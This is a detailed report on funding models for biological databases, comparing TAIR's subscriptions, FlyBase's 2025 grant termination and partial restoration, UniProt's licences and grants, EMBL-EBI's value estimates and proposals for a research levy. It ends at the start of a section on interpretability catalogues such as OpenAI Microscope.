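The size of the field matters just as much. Hundreds of universities study Arabidopsis, and Phoenix estimates that about 4,000 new research articles on it appear each year. If a database on a less-studied plant had the same costs but only 20 interested institutions, each would have to pay $43,000.

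The subscription model also requires that subscribers find it hard to leave. If Phoenix raises all its fees by 10%, it comes out ahead only if the resulting cancellations remove less than one eleventh, or about 9%, of its revenue base. Arjun Krishnan, a scientist who answered TAIR's 2009 appeal for comments, wrote that "rarely does a day go by when I don't use TAIR", and a librarian who cancels a service like that will get complaints. TAIR also had no close substitute. Araport was free, but it took most of its curated gene summaries and descriptions of mutants from TAIR. *The Arabidopsis Information Resource in 2024* (Reiser, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports that over 95% of institutions still renewed each year, despite modest increases for inflation.

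In 2016, Reiser and colleagues were cautious about recommending subscriptions to other databases. They thought a small or new database might raise too little money, and that some databases without a grant would do better to deposit their data in an archive or merge into a larger resource.

A database can also satisfy the inequality by spending less. Reiser, Proia and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Recent major changes to TAIR* that curation is slower than it was at the peak of NSF funding. So the fees keep the database maintained, but on a less ambitious scale than the grant did.

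### Should readers pay for publicly funded knowledge?

Taxpayers funded most of the research that TAIR's curators summarize, and they funded TAIR itself for 14 years. Phoenix now claims ownership of the database. Users had already made a well-developed case against charging for it in comments they left in 2009.

Eric Lyons, then a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, argued that fees wouldn't save the public any money. Most users were academics, so the cost would move from TAIR's single grant to hundreds of its users' grants, with extra paperwork for everyone. Researchers still preparing their first grant application would lose access. He also expected scientists to stop contributing data to a site they couldn't use freely, which would eventually force it to close. Ernest Retzel, another user, knew of no fee-charging database that had lasted. He feared that fees would create a divide between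 rich and poor laboratories, and that TAIR's staff would spend their time on accounts instead of new tools.

TAIR replied that it had no alternative and that it would limit the harm. Phoenix, a nonprofit, spends the fees on the service. The data become free after a year, and teachers and poorer countries don't pay. Reiser and colleagues add that many countries now share the cost, whereas US taxpayers used to pay nearly all of it.

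TAIR survived the introduction of fees, contrary to one prediction, and the prediction about contributions was also wrong, at least in the first year. Lyons was mostly right about the money. Universities, consortia and governments provided 82% of subscription revenue in 2015, and much of that was public money that reached TAIR indirectly. Countries shared the cost, but not very evenly. China and the US accounted for 43% of TAIR's use and 61% of the revenue from institutions and governments, so the rest of the world still paid less than its share of use.

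Whether the fee was justified depends on what would have happened without it. In 2013 the four remaining staff seem to have faced a choice between a current database with a fee and a free one that nobody updated. In that case, the fee looks better even for many non-subscribers, who get newly curated data after a year instead of never. If the NSF would eventually have restored its funding, a free and maintained TAIR would have been better still. In 2009 the NSF had left open the possibility of reconsidering how it funds long-term infrastructure. Phoenix may have made it easier for the NSF to leave its policy unchanged by showing that users would pay.

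### TAIR in 2026

Subscriptions have now funded TAIR for almost as long as grants did. The database is maintained, but access to it is restricted. Its mix of subscribers has shifted since the early years. The table appears to combine revenue from institutions and consortia in one figure.

| Subscriber | Number, October 2015 | Number, August 2025 | Share of subscription revenue, 2015 | Share reported in 2024 |
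|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single institutions | 146 | 220 | 55% | 61% |
| Consortia | 4 | 10 | with institutions | with institutions |
| Countries | 2 | 1 | 27% | 25% |
| Companies | 10 | 5 | 16% | 10% |
| Individuals | 240 | 517 | 2% | 3% |

The subscription income has been enough for some large projects. In May 2024 Phoenix replaced a website whose software was more than 20 years old, and Phoenix Bioinformatics' *Release Notes* list new features as recently as 27 March 2026. It wasn't enough to fully fund a new edition of the Arabidopsis reference genome, which researchers wanted. The NSF had paid for TAIR's earlier editions, but this time Berardini and her colleagues sought a grant and didn't get one. TAIR provided the computers and coordination, and over 100 scientists volunteered their time. The organizers planned on 14 months but took about 30 to submit the genome to GenBank, the US sequence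 archive, and in February 2026 they were still working through the European archive's checks.

The published figures don't show whether use of TAIR has declined recently. In a 2024 article, Reiser and colleagues reported almost 8 million views of gene pages over 12 months, or about 660,000 a month. In a 2026 article, they reported "well over" 200,000 a month for 2024 to 2025. The change could reflect a real decline, a different way of counting, or the removal of automated traffic, since Phoenix has been blocking programs that AI companies use to copy the site in bulk.

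Phoenix's finances look stable but tight. Intellispect's *Phoenix Bioinformatics Corporation*, a summary of US tax filings, shows revenue of $1.9 million and expenses of $2.1 million in 2022, and expenses had grown faster than revenue over the previous eight years. Lucidodata's *Phoenix Bioinformatics Corporation* reports revenue of $2.2 million in 2023. These totals cover the whole organization, so they don't show whether TAIR alone breaks even.

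The loss of a national subscriber may matter more than a small deficit in one year. National subscriptions provided a quarter of TAIR's subscription revenue in the 2024 figures, and by August 2025 only one national subscriber was left. If that subscriber still pays close to that share, a single government could cut TAIR's budget about as sharply as the NSF did in 2010. The other subscribers also depend on public budgets. Reiser and colleagues accept that TAIR's future still depends on well-funded research, because universities have less to spend on databases when their grants shrink.

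## FlyBase: a database whose grant was terminated

The US government terminated the main grant for FlyBase, the fruit fly database, in May 2025, when it had more than three and a half years left to run. Funding for the American staff was restored in March 2026, but not for the curators in Cambridge, England, who add most of the new data. The curators now ask fly laboratories for yearly contributions.

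### One grant for four sites

The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), funded FlyBase from its start in 1992 through a grant to Harvard. *FlyBase 2.0* describes a consortium of curators, developers and educators at Harvard, Indiana University, the University of Cambridge and the University of New Mexico. Harvard passed part of the grant to the other three universities as subawards. The grant made up about 90% of FlyBase's funding and covered the website, the server and about 16 salaries, according to The Transmitter's *FlyBase funding squashed amid Harvard grant terminations*.

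FlyBase has served more than 4,000 laboratories, according to The Transmitter's *Harvard University lays off fly database team*. By 2013, it had over 2.5 million pages that drew on more than 42,000 research papers, according to *FlyBase 102*. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Funding Cuts Endanger the Massive Fruit Fly Database* put the number of papers at more than 87,000 in 2025, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of paper. One scientist told the Crimson that she had used FlyBase every day during her five-year doctorate.

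FlyBase's NIH award had already fallen by 36%, before adjusting for inflation, from $3,335,768 in fiscal 2020 to $2,127,948 in fiscal 2024, according to NIH's grant records. But the 2024 award began a new grant due to run until January 2029. On paper, FlyBase therefore had more secure funding in May 2025 than nearly all the database providers in the survey that Imker cites.

### From termination to layoffs

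In April 2025 the Trump administration froze $2.2 billion in grants to Harvard, accusing the university of failing to confront discrimination and antisemitism on campus. It then terminated grants in May. Harvard Medical School's *Recent federal actions against Harvard have endangered scientific research* counts more than 350 terminated grants and contracts at the medical school alone, worth about $230 million a year. Norbert Perrimon, the Harvard geneticist who held FlyBase's grant, told The Transmitter that the database was in trouble only because its money came through Harvard.

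The FlyBase team had also collected a small income from voluntary user fees for a few years. The freeze covered these fees too, because they counted as supplementary income on the federal grant.

Harvard kept paying the staff for several months. In July Perrimon applied to a university fund meant to keep professors' research going after their grants were cancelled, but on 8 August the Faculty of Arts and Sciences turned him down. The database was shared between that faculty and the medical school, where Perrimon has his main post. A spokesman told the Crimson that the fund was only for senior and tenure-track professors in Arts and Sciences.

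On 11 August, FlyBase's eight Harvard employees, about a third of the team, learned on a video call that they would lose their jobs. Four worked full-time and four part-time, and the last were due to leave by mid-October. FlyBase's only curator in New Mexico lost her position at the end of August.

The appeal to laboratories had started before the layoffs, but most laboratories had no way to pay. The Alliance of Genome Resources' *FlyBase needs your help!* directed European groups to Cambridge and asked everyone else to email and wait. In late August the team wrote to fly researchers across the United States about a new donation site at Indiana. Two days later, 19 current and former leaders of the Drosophila Board, which represents fly researchers, asked Harvard's president for another year of support.

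Even willing donors had trouble because some research grants don't allow donations. FlyBase told users that it was therefore setting up "user access fees", which it could invoice like any other research expense. It was still working on the invoicing system in October.

TAIR's grants shrank over four years, which gave its staff time to try sponsorship and then plan subscriptions. FlyBase lost nearly all its income at once, and its staff had to ask for donations before most laboratories had any way to send them.

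### Who replaced the money

By late August 2025, the four sites were in very different positions.

| Site | Replacement money | How long it would last |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | European fly laboratories, emergency funding from the Wellcome Trust (a British medical charity), the university | One to two years |
| Indiana | Reserve funds of Thom Kaufman, a professor there, and an NIH supplement to the Bloomington fly stock centre | One year |
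| Harvard | Temporary university funding | Until October 2025 |
| New Mexico | None | Curator left at the end of August |

The American teams had raised about $75,000 from donors by early September and about $150,000, or about 7% of one year's grant, by October. Perrimon had told the Crimson that most private foundations were not interested. The Transmitter's *Fly database secures funding for another year, but future remains in flux* reports that someone then made a large gift after reading the publication's coverage of the layoffs.

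FlyBase (2025) announced in its October update that it could keep operating through the coming year. It thanked The Navigation Fund, a philanthropic organization, along with Seemay Chou and Jed McCaleb for a gift, and also acknowledged an anonymous donor, the Genetics Society of America and several fly biologists. FlyBase didn't say in the update how much each had given or which site would receive the money.

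The rescue was impressive, but other databases could hardly plan on one like it. It needed a large, organized field, press coverage and a wealthy reader. It also relied on the NIH, which paid for part of the year at Indiana through the stock centre. It gave the remaining staff more time, but about nine people had already lost their jobs.

### The court ruling and the partial return of the grant

In September 2025, federal judge Allison Burroughs struck down the freeze on Harvard's funding. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard's Funds Are Back. Can Its Scientists Trust the Government Again?* reports that most of the university's money was back by October. FlyBase's funding was not, and Perrimon told The Transmitter that month that he had no news of the grant.

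In March 2026, about six months after the ruling, FlyBase announced that NHGRI had restored funding for the US-based teams but that the Cambridge subaward, which had paid for most new curation, remained terminated. Virtual Fly Brain's *FlyBase Funding* (2026) reproduces the announcement.

The likely reason is that Cambridge was affected by both the dispute with Harvard and a separate, general restriction on sending US grant money abroad. The court's ruling on Harvard would not have removed that restriction. Global Biodata Coalition's *Safeguarding Global Biodata Resources in a Challenging Funding Landscape* reports that several major databases expected new limits on payments to overseas partners from 1 July 2025, and FlyBase attributes Cambridge's loss to "the abrupt termination of foreign subawards".

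Money was also slow to return elsewhere at Harvard, and the computational biologist Sean Eddy fared worse than FlyBase. He leads a group whose software scientists around the world use to compare DNA and protein sequences. Texas Public Radio's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026) reports that in May 2026 his laboratory was nearly empty, and he still had neither his grant nor any word from the NIH about it. He had let go almost all of his dozen or more staff.

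The restored money also reached Harvard about five months after the last of the FlyBase staff there were due to leave. Nature's *Model organism databases face budget cuts and closures* describes two of the curators who received notice. Sian Gramates had worked on FlyBase for more than 20 years and was looking forward to retiring, and Victoria Jenkins was looking for work outside science. The money can fund their posts again, but replacements would need time to learn what they knew.

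Cambridge now asks each laboratory for £200, €200 or $250 a year per fly researcher. It prefers card payments through the university's online shop because processing invoices takes staff time.

Whether this can work depends on how much the Cambridge team costs. The grant paid about 16 salaries: eight at Harvard, three at Indiana, one in New Mexico and, by subtraction, about four at Cambridge. Assuming each costs $100,000 a year with overheads, the team needs roughly $400,000 a year, or the suggested contribution from 1,600 researchers. That is 200 groups of eight, about 5% of the 4,000 laboratories, so the target looks reachable. But contributions are voluntary, so each laboratory has a reason to leave them to others, and the team has to persuade the same people again every year.

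### What continued and what slowed

The website stayed online throughout. In August 2025 the team had enough money to keep it running for only about another year, but in June 2026 FlyBase (2026) still offered its search pages, genome browsers and downloads.

However, FlyBase no longer offered BLAST, a major tool that finds sequences similar to one the user enters. The menu marked it as unavailable and sent visitors to a trial version run by the Alliance of Genome Resources, a consortium that FlyBase helped to found. Without this function, FlyBase might count as dead under the strict rule applied to the 1997 list, which would be absurd for a site that thousands of people use.

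FlyBase also continued to publish releases, with one in March 2026 and a second on 18 June. Its staff kept up *Papers with technical advances*, a list of new methods papers on the FlyBase wiki, which has a section for every month from January 2025 to September 2026. Maintaining a reading list takes much less effort than curating the papers on it, so the list is evidence that someone is still looking after the site, but little more.

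Curation never stopped completely. In June 2025, Perrimon planned to freeze the database and raise enough money for two or three people to move its contents to the Alliance. By October, donations had made that plan unnecessary, and the president of the Drosophila Board said the curators could continue searching the literature for new papers.

FlyBase almost certainly curated papers more slowly after losing about nine people, some of them experienced curators. Its team had numbered roughly 24, if the eight people at Harvard were a third of it. Brian Calvi, who leads the Indiana team, had warned in August 2025 that the database would get fewer updates and lose functions as a result. Counting the papers that FlyBase fully curated in each release before and after that month would measure the slowdown. Release dates wouldn't be enough, because FlyBase could keep the same release schedule while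 adding half as many new entries.

British grants pay Cambridge staff to label gene functions and to curate data on gene activity in single cells, so that work was safer. The NIH money had paid for the core work of recording mutations and their effects on the fly, which now depends on the new contributions. If they fall short, FlyBase expects to be "frozen in its current state and become progressively less useful".

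A freeze would also affect databases that reuse FlyBase's entries. Virtual Fly Brain, a British catalogue of the fly's nervous system, has its own funding from Wellcome. But it takes its records of genes, gene variants and fly stocks from FlyBase, so it would stop receiving new data from there.

There is less evidence about user support. The site still has its help pages and contact form, but these don't show outsiders how long the team takes to answer. Support may well be slower, since the team has fewer staff and also has to collect contributions and thank donors.

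FlyBase is therefore still maintained, by a smaller team. Most follow-up counts would record no change at all between 2024 and 2026.

### The Alliance of Genome Resources

FlyBase had planned to move much of its work into the Alliance long before the crisis. The Alliance is a consortium of the databases on the mouse, rat, zebrafish, fruit fly, a roundworm and yeast, and the Gene Ontology group. The frog database joined later. The abstract of FlyBase's 2024 grant lists transferring its data and processes to the Alliance as an aim, with a target of 2028.

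The first argument for pooling the databases is that they duplicate work. Each developed separately in the 1990s, with its own software and its own way of recording the same kinds of fact. *Perspectives on tracking data reuse across biodata resources* calls this a substantial inefficiency, because each database has to maintain its own system and users have to learn them all. Someone studying what the counterparts of a human disease gene do in flies, worms and mice would once have visited three sites with three layouts. At a 2016 meeting, according to *The Allied Genetics Conference 2016*, the NIH's director, Francis Collins, praised the databases but said that their lack of shared standards held back comparisons between species.

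*Updates to the Alliance of Genome Resources central infrastructure* describes how the Alliance accordingly divides the work between a central unit, which develops and maintains common software, and "knowledge centers" for the member databases. *WormBase 2024* reports that the roundworm database is moving its core systems to the Alliance, but its staff will continue to curate papers and deal with worm researchers.

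The members adopted this arrangement partly under pressure from NHGRI, which told them in 2016 that it would reduce their funding and urged them to reorganize. *The Alliance of Genome Resources* gives the planned cut as 30% by fiscal 2021, while BioEd Online's *Funding for model organism databases in trouble* gives it as 30% to 40%, starting in 2017, from a total of $17.6 million for five databases. The American Society for Cell Biology (ASCB) published a call for members to sign a letter of protest. The protesters' best figure came from Genes to Genomes' *Action alert support model organism database funding*, which put NIH spending on research with these species at more than $5 billion a year. The five databases cost about a third of one percent of that.

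NHGRI set up the Alliance that September, and ASCB later reported that cuts to the individual databases had begun. The NIH's budget request for 2020 also proposed cutting the programme that supported the Alliance itself by 14.5%. FlyBase's award fell by 36% between 2020 and 2024, about as much as the cut NHGRI had announced in 2016.

Sharing software is unlikely to save that much by itself. In an invented example, six equal databases each spend a quarter of their budget on software, then switch to one shared system that costs twice as much as each old one. Together they save about 17% of their total budget. Curators would still have to read the same number of papers, so a cut of 30% or more would probably have to come partly out of curation, unless they could work much faster.

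NHGRI was counting on artificial intelligence to lower costs, according to Hugo Bellen, a fly geneticist who criticized the plan in the interview *Lord of the fruit flies*. He thought AI could take over some of the work, but that experts still had to extract the facts and connect them, and that much of what matters for one species is irrelevant to others. He also pointed out that the Alliance gets its primary data from the species databases, so underfunding them would eventually leave the Alliance short of data.

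Bellen was speaking in 2022, so his estimate of what AI can do may already be out of date. His point about the supply of data doesn't depend on that estimate, and FlyBase's experience supports it. The Cambridge curators supply data to both FlyBase and the Alliance, so if they stop, the Alliance's fly pages will become outdated however good its software is.

*The Saccharomyces Genome Database* reports that the yeast database had more than 6.8 million page views a year by 2020. About half were views of summaries of single genes. Evidently most visitors come for details of one species and not for comparisons. But a gene summary is also a standard page, which shared software could produce for every member.

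In 2025 the Alliance was useful to FlyBase mainly as a fallback. Its grants went to other institutions, so the action against Harvard did not affect them, and it could offer a sequence search and a place to move the data later. Pooling would have protected FlyBase much less from a policy change at NHGRI, the main funder of both.

### Cuts to other databases in 2025 and 2026

FlyBase was the most exposed of the group. According to a published summary of Nature's article, the databases on mice, rats, zebrafish, yeast, frogs, roundworms and Arabidopsis also faced funding losses that threatened their curation and staffing. For TAIR, the Arabidopsis database, the danger is presumably indirect, through its subscribers' budgets.

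The problem extended beyond databases on single species. In 2025 the Global Biodata Coalition, a group of research funders, reported that many of the biological databases it lists as core relied heavily on US money. The restrictions on overseas payments were already disrupting their collaborations, and some had started emergency fundraising campaigns or asked users for fees, much as FlyBase had.

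The size of the cuts is hard to establish, but NIH's *ODSS-NHGRI Collaboration* (2025) gives one indication. NIH's data science office added around $2 million a year to NHGRI's projects from 2020 to 2024, but only $926,502 in 2025, of which $300,000 went to the Alliance's central software. Some of this money pays for training, so the drop is only a rough guide to what databases lost. In early 2026 Congress restored much of the research funding that the administration had tried to cut. By May, science advocates were warning that the money was reaching researchers too slowly, according to Texas Public Radio.

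## Who pays for the databases that last

FlyBase got about 90% of its money through one grant, while TAIR has been funded by subscriptions for more than a decade. In *Who Bears the Burden of Long-Lived Molecular Biology Databases?*, Imker (2020) tried to establish who funded and who ran the 105 databases in her census that had been available for more than 15 years.

### Funders and operators of 67 databases

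In March 2018, about a year after the census, Imker tried all 105 databases again and dropped 12. Five addresses had stopped working, six sites were broken or carried warnings not to use them, and one database had formally closed. Of the other 93, she kept the 67 whose staff had published an update in *Nucleic Acids Research* at least five years after their first article there. She wanted to know who had kept the databases going, and a first article may only mention the money that created one.

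For each database, she read the last update article published before 2017 and recorded every organization named as a supporter. She identified the operator from the authors' affiliations, the web address and the site's own description. She found listed supporters for 63 of the databases, 89 organizations in all.

| Type of organization | Databases it supported (of 63) | Databases it ran (of 67) |
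|---|---|---|
| Government bodies | 59 | 23 |
| Universities | 15 | 27 |
| Charities and other nonprofits | 12 | 9 |
| Companies | 8 | 2 |
| Consortia | 6 | 5 |
| Scientific societies | 4 | 1 |

Many databases had several kinds of supporter, but 34 named only government bodies. The NIH supported the most databases, 29, followed by the European Commission with 13. Nineteen companies were among the supporters, but 11 of them supported the same database, IMGT/HLA, which records variants of the human genes that doctors use to match transplant donors with patients.

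Fifty organizations ran the databases and 89 supported them. Government bodies were less dominant among the organizations that ran databases than among those that supported them. Universities ran 27 of the 67 databases, though no university ran more than two. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), which Imker counts as a government body because its member states fund it, ran eight.

Imker counted the supporters named in the articles without measuring how much each gave, so an organization that lent some computer time counts as much as one that paid every salary. The articles also omit some supporters. KEGG's article named only government bodies, but the database's founder told Imker that other kinds of organization paid too, and by 2017 public money covered just 10% of its running costs. The count of 34 databases with only government support is therefore probably too high.

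### Why survivors can't show what works

Imker studied only databases that had survived, so the findings do not show that government money keeps databases alive. That conclusion depends on how the failed databases were funded.

Suppose that 160 databases started together, that 63 survived, and that governments supported 59 of the survivors, as in Imker's sample. If governments had also supported 91 of the 97 failures, the survival rates would be almost the same with support (39%, or 59 of 150) as without it (40%, or 4 of 10). If governments had supported only 60 of the failures, the survival rates would be 50% with support (59 of 119) and 10% without it (4 of 41). Imker's data fit both cases equally well.

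The same caution applies to the finding that 39 of the 63 databases had several funders. Having several may protect a database, but one that has run for 20 years has also had more time to find them. Imker also required a late update article, which selected for databases whose staff still had time to write one.

Twenty of these databases named a single government funder and no other source of funding, so a database can last a long time that way. The sample can't show how likely that is, because it includes only survivors. Estimating the odds would require the full census, which includes the dead databases, and a comparison of the funders named in the first articles of databases that started in the same years. Even then, a difference in survival may only reflect that some funders are good at picking databases that would have lasted anyway.

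### UniProt's grants and licences

The protein database UniProt has used several funding models, so its history shows how they work in practice. It began in 1986 as Swiss-Prot, a research project at the University of Geneva. According to Gabella and colleagues, a Swiss research grant supported it until a funding crisis in 1996. Ten years is a long time for a database to run on repeated grants, and such funding usually ends this way.

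After negotiations with the Swiss government, the SIB Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics opened in 1998 to pay half of the database's costs. A new company, GeneBio, was to raise the other half by selling licences to commercial users, while academics kept free access. The database needed about €8 million a year. Licences cost from €2,500 for a start-up to €90,000 for the largest firms, and the royalties soon far exceeded the government's contribution. By 2004 the group had grown to 80 people, and the database had more than quadrupled in size in six years.

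Swiss-Prot gave up this income. SIB formed the UniProt consortium with European and American partners, and the consortium won an NIH grant and made the database free for everyone (Gabella and colleagues date the change to 2002 in one place and 2004 in another). Charging companies for a licence conflicts with open access and can stop other databases from reusing the entries. By 2018 the Swiss government paid about 39% of UniProt's costs, the NIH 32% and EMBL 25%. Having several funders is safer than relying on one grant, but the Swiss and American shares both came in four-year grants.

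Voluntary contributions from companies would avoid the conflict with open access, but Swiss-Prot's commercial users preferred a compulsory licence because a gift is hard to justify in an annual budget. IMGT/HLA, which 11 companies support, may be an exception because firms that sell tissue-typing tests need exactly its data, and there are few enough of them to notice who isn't paying.

Charging depositors works better for repositories than for curated databases, which have few depositors, as TAIR found. Dryad, a general repository for research data, charges for deposits. But that income depends on new deposits, and old files still need hosting after deposits stop.

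Gabella and colleagues estimated what different sources could bring in towards UniProt's €20 million a year.

| Source | Assumption | Yearly income |
|---|---|---|
| Company licences | More than 15,000 companies pay €500 to €10,000 each | About €20 million |
| User subscriptions | 83,000 users pay €20 a month | About €20 million |
| Advertising | 56 million page views | €1.3 million at most |
| Donations | 1% of users give €13 | About €115,000 |

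The figures in the top two rows are upper limits, because they were calculated as if nobody would leave when the price rose from zero. For licences, a tenth of the companies would have been enough at Swiss-Prot's old prices. Advertising and donations would bring in too little to support UniProt, even after any plausible correction to the estimates.

### A permanent institute

EMBL's European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), near Cambridge in England, is the clearest example of core funding. According to Frontier Economics' *Open data* (2026), which the institute commissioned, it has about 30 open databases, most of them run with outside partners, and the equivalent of 646 full-time staff. EMBL's member states provide the largest share of the money. Databases inside such an institute can share its computers, and the institute's managers can reassign staff when a grant ends.

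But core funding rarely covers everything. EMBL-EBI held 173 active grants in 2025. When Gabella and colleagues described PRIDE, the institute's database of protein measurements, only a quarter of its money came from EMBL-EBI. A five-year grant from the Wellcome Trust supplied half, and a British research council paid the rest. Even a database with a permanent home can therefore depend on renewals for three quarters of its budget.

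Gabella and colleagues see inflexibility as the main weakness of institutional funding, since the budget may not keep up with the volume of data. Another weakness is that a useful database at a small university benefits from EMBL-EBI's stability only if the institute takes it on, and the institute can't take on hundreds of them.

### What users say the databases are worth

Operators of free databases have no sales figures to show funders, so several have commissioned estimates of their databases' value. One of the most detailed, by Frontier Economics for EMBL-EBI, multiplies the average value per user by the number of users, though neither number is easy to find.

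Frontier Economics estimated the number of users from the 41 million internet addresses that contacted EMBL-EBI's site in 2024. It divided them by 80 because a 2010 study of web traffic had found that, over a year, a site records about 80 times as many addresses as visitors. After small adjustments for shared addresses, home working and other ways of downloading data, it estimated that there were about 520,000 users. More recent research suggests that the right divisor could be 40, which would double every result.

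The value per user came from a survey with more than 2,500 responses. Respondents would pay an average of £3,352 a year to keep their access. Across all users, this comes to £1.7 billion a year, or 16 times what the databases cost to run. Respondents also thought the databases saved them 11 hours a week. At £46 an hour, this time is worth £11.8 billion a year, or 108 times the cost. Both figures measure the same benefit, so adding them would count it twice.

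The lower figure is more believable, because people find it hard to imagine their work without a tool they use every day. Among those who explained their answer about time, 27% said they couldn't estimate it, found the question irrelevant or refused to answer, and another 11% had guessed. Frontier Economics repeated the calculation without these answers and reports no material change. However, the study applies the respondents' average to everyone, and they may be unrepresentative because heavy users are more likely to fill in a long survey about a database.

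The ratios imply that the databases cost roughly £109 million a year, or about £210 per user, so they would be worth their cost even if their true average value per user were a fifteenth of what respondents said.

A more serious limitation is that the survey question was about losing all of EMBL-EBI's databases at once. Funders usually face smaller decisions, such as whether to cut a budget by 10% or let one database close. Even if the databases' total value is huge, a budget cut might do little harm if the institute can find savings, or a great deal if it removes the only curators who understand a subject. To help funders with these decisions, a study would have to estimate what users lose when, for example, a database is updated half as often.

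### Why value does not produce a payer

Nobody receives the £11.8 billion as money. A university whose biologists each save 11 hours a week pays the same salaries and gets more research for them, but it has no new cash to pass on to EMBL-EBI. Of the survey respondents who explained how much they would pay, 38% had based their answer on what they or their institution could afford, and one wrote, "It is invaluable, but I don't have my own funding".

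Companies have money to support these databases, but they can already use the data without paying. CSIL (2025), a research institute that studied UniProt's costs and benefits, lists Pfizer, Roche and Novartis among the firms that rely on it. EMBL-EBI's *Measuring the value and impact of UniProt* reports that more than 183,000 patent publications mention UniProt or its resources, and names the Swiss government, EMBL and the NIH as its funders. A drug company that uses UniProt contributes through its taxes, but no more than a firm of the same size that doesn't use it.

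Governments also have reason to let each other pay for databases. In 2016 the United States accounted for about 27% of UniProt's use, so most of the benefit of an American grant goes to people elsewhere. An official who reads a value study may agree that a database deserves support but not that her own agency should provide it. The decision may also be made by someone else. FlyBase lost its grant in a political dispute with Harvard, and an estimate of its value to biologists probably wouldn't have changed that.

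### A fixed share of research budgets

Gabella and colleagues' preferred solution is a levy. Each agency that funds life science would set aside the same fraction of its research grants, and a neutral body would distribute the money to the most important databases. The rate is

*r* = *C* / *R*

where *C* is the yearly cost of the core databases and *R* is the participating agencies' yearly spending on life science research. The paper puts *C* at €190 million and *R* at €21 billion, so *r* is about 0.9%. UniProt alone would need about 0.1%.

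The €21 billion is the combined life science budget of five funders: the NIH, the European Commission, the Wellcome Trust, and the Swiss and Japanese agencies. The €190 million is much less certain. Gabella and colleagues started with 26 databases that had applied for core status in Europe, which together cost about €70 million. They scaled this cost up by population, from the 435 million inhabitants of the databases' countries to all of Europe, the United States and Japan. But the cost of a database has little to do with population, because curators at a database like UniProt would read the same papers even if the countries that fund it had twice as many people.

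The agencies can almost certainly afford the levy, even if the cost estimate is too low. If the true cost were double, the rate would still be only 1.8%, and a separate international proposal suggested 1.5% to 2%.

Dividing the bill is harder. At a flat rate, the NIH would have paid more than three quarters of it, because it spends so much more on research than the other four. The NIH was then paying about a third of UniProt's costs, so the levy would have made UniProt more dependent on one American agency, which looks like a serious flaw after the events of 2025.

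Gabella and colleagues also describe a version with three sizes of funder, in which the NIH pays 49%, the European Commission 30% and the other three 7% each. They consider this fairer, but the Swiss agency might disagree, because it would pay more than four times as much as at a flat rate. Its research budget is less than a sixty-fifth of the NIH's, so at a flat rate it would pay at most about €300,000 towards UniProt's €20 million, compared with €1.4 million at 7%.

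No authority can make these agencies join, so each can still hope that the others will pay. But the levy reduces the number of parties who have to agree. Unlike UniProt's 83,000 monthly users, a few dozen funders can meet, bargain and see who hasn't joined.

The idea has made little progress since 2018. The Global Biodata Coalition, which would be the natural body to organize it, reports "some support". But its *Innovative Funding Models for a Sustainable Biodata Future* warns that such a fund would be very difficult to set up and might not keep pace with the growth of data. It also discusses Johnson and Bourne's proposal to adapt the cap-and-trade system used in pollution control. Each organization would have a fixed obligation to support databases and could trade that obligation with others. The coalition suspects this is too radical for many of its members.

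### Core databases and the rest

Any shared fund needs a list of databases to pay for, and two organizations have each drawn one up. ELIXIR, which links national centres for biological data across Europe, has a list of Core Data Resources, and the Global Biodata Coalition has a worldwide list of Global Core Biodata Resources. UniProt is on both lists.

Teams apply to have their databases listed, and experts assess each database. ELIXIR's criteria include scientific quality, the size of the community that uses a database, the reliability of its service, and its governance and impact. The Global Biodata Coalition chose its first set in 2022, added more in 2023 and now lists 52. HGNC, the team that assigns official names to human genes, explains in *The Global Biodata Coalition* that being listed marks a database as "worthy of long term funding".

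Being listed as a core database does not guarantee funding. When the first list came out, Eric Green, who then directed the US genome institute that funded FlyBase, called it "a starting point" for discussions with funders, as GBIF reported. In 2025 the Global Biodata Coalition found that 32 of the 52 core databases received US federal money, and estimated that 26 depended on it as their main or critical source. At a meeting of their managers, changes in US policy were already harming more than half of the databases represented, and some had frozen updates.

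Funders sometimes share the cost of a single resource. An alliance of 26 funders, led by the Wellcome Trust, supports Europe PMC, a free database of biomedical papers that EMBL-EBI runs. Each funder presumably wants people to be able to read the research it has paid for, which gives it a direct reason to join. Such a reason is harder to find for a catalogue of fly genes. An alliance of this kind also needs one member willing to lead it.

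The Global Biodata Coalition has gained money and staff. In March 2026 it announced a European Commission grant of €5 million over five years and a new home at EMBL-EBI. The grant is for the coalition's own work. Even if the coalition gave all of it to the core databases, each would get about €19,000 a year, which wouldn't pay for one curator.

In early 2026 Guy Cochrane, scientific head of the Global Biodata Coalition, wrote in *Why securing the sustainability of biodata resources has never been more important* that many of the most heavily used databases still had only short-term grants from a few funders. This was ten years after the meeting that led to the coalition. In its new strategy, published in July 2026, the coalition promises to start trials of different funding models that year and to hold another round of core selection in 2027. The main risks it lists include changes in funders'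 priorities, too little investment in the trials, and a reputation for discussion over action.

Most databases are on neither list. The 26 European candidates cost an average of about €2.7 million a year each, so a levy of €190 million would support about 70 databases at that cost. Imker's census found 1,727 databases from one journal alone. Many of those have closed and most are probably much cheaper to run, but a fund designed for the core databases would still leave out the great majority.

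For now, a database that isn't chosen is no worse off. It can still apply for research grants, look for a host institution or ask its users for money. A levy could leave it worse off. In Gabella and colleagues' version, agencies would give their ordinary grants only to research projects, and databases would have to rely on the shared fund. A small database that the fund rejected would then lose access to the grants that most databases have relied on. New databases would be in the weakest position because they can't yet show that anyone uses them.

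Funders could avoid this by keeping some grants for new and specialist databases, alongside a levy for the established ones. The coalition's 2026 strategy includes a better inventory of all biological databases and more contact with specialist ones outside the core, but commits no money to them.

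## What has happened to published interpretability catalogues

Catalogues of neural networks are fewer and younger than biological databases, and nobody seems to have counted how many have survived, so the evidence consists of individual cases. These range from a university web page that has probably lasted about nine years to a company's service that lasted about 14 months. It is unclear whether the original sites of three other catalogues, including OpenAI Microscope, still work.

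### OpenAI Microscope at its launch

OpenAI released Microscope in mid-April 2020. On 16 April, The Next Web's *Check out these gorgeous visualizations of popular neural networks* (2020) presented it mainly as a source of striking pictures. VentureBeat (2020) reported that it held millions of images and covered some of the most studied vision networks. These networks included AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, and InceptionV1, which won in 2014.

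A visitor chose a network, shown as a diagram of connected layers, and then a layer and a unit. InfoQ describes two of the site's controls by analogy with a microscope. "Location" set where the microscope pointed, and "technique" set the type of lens, so a visitor could view the same unit with each of the site's visualizations in turn.

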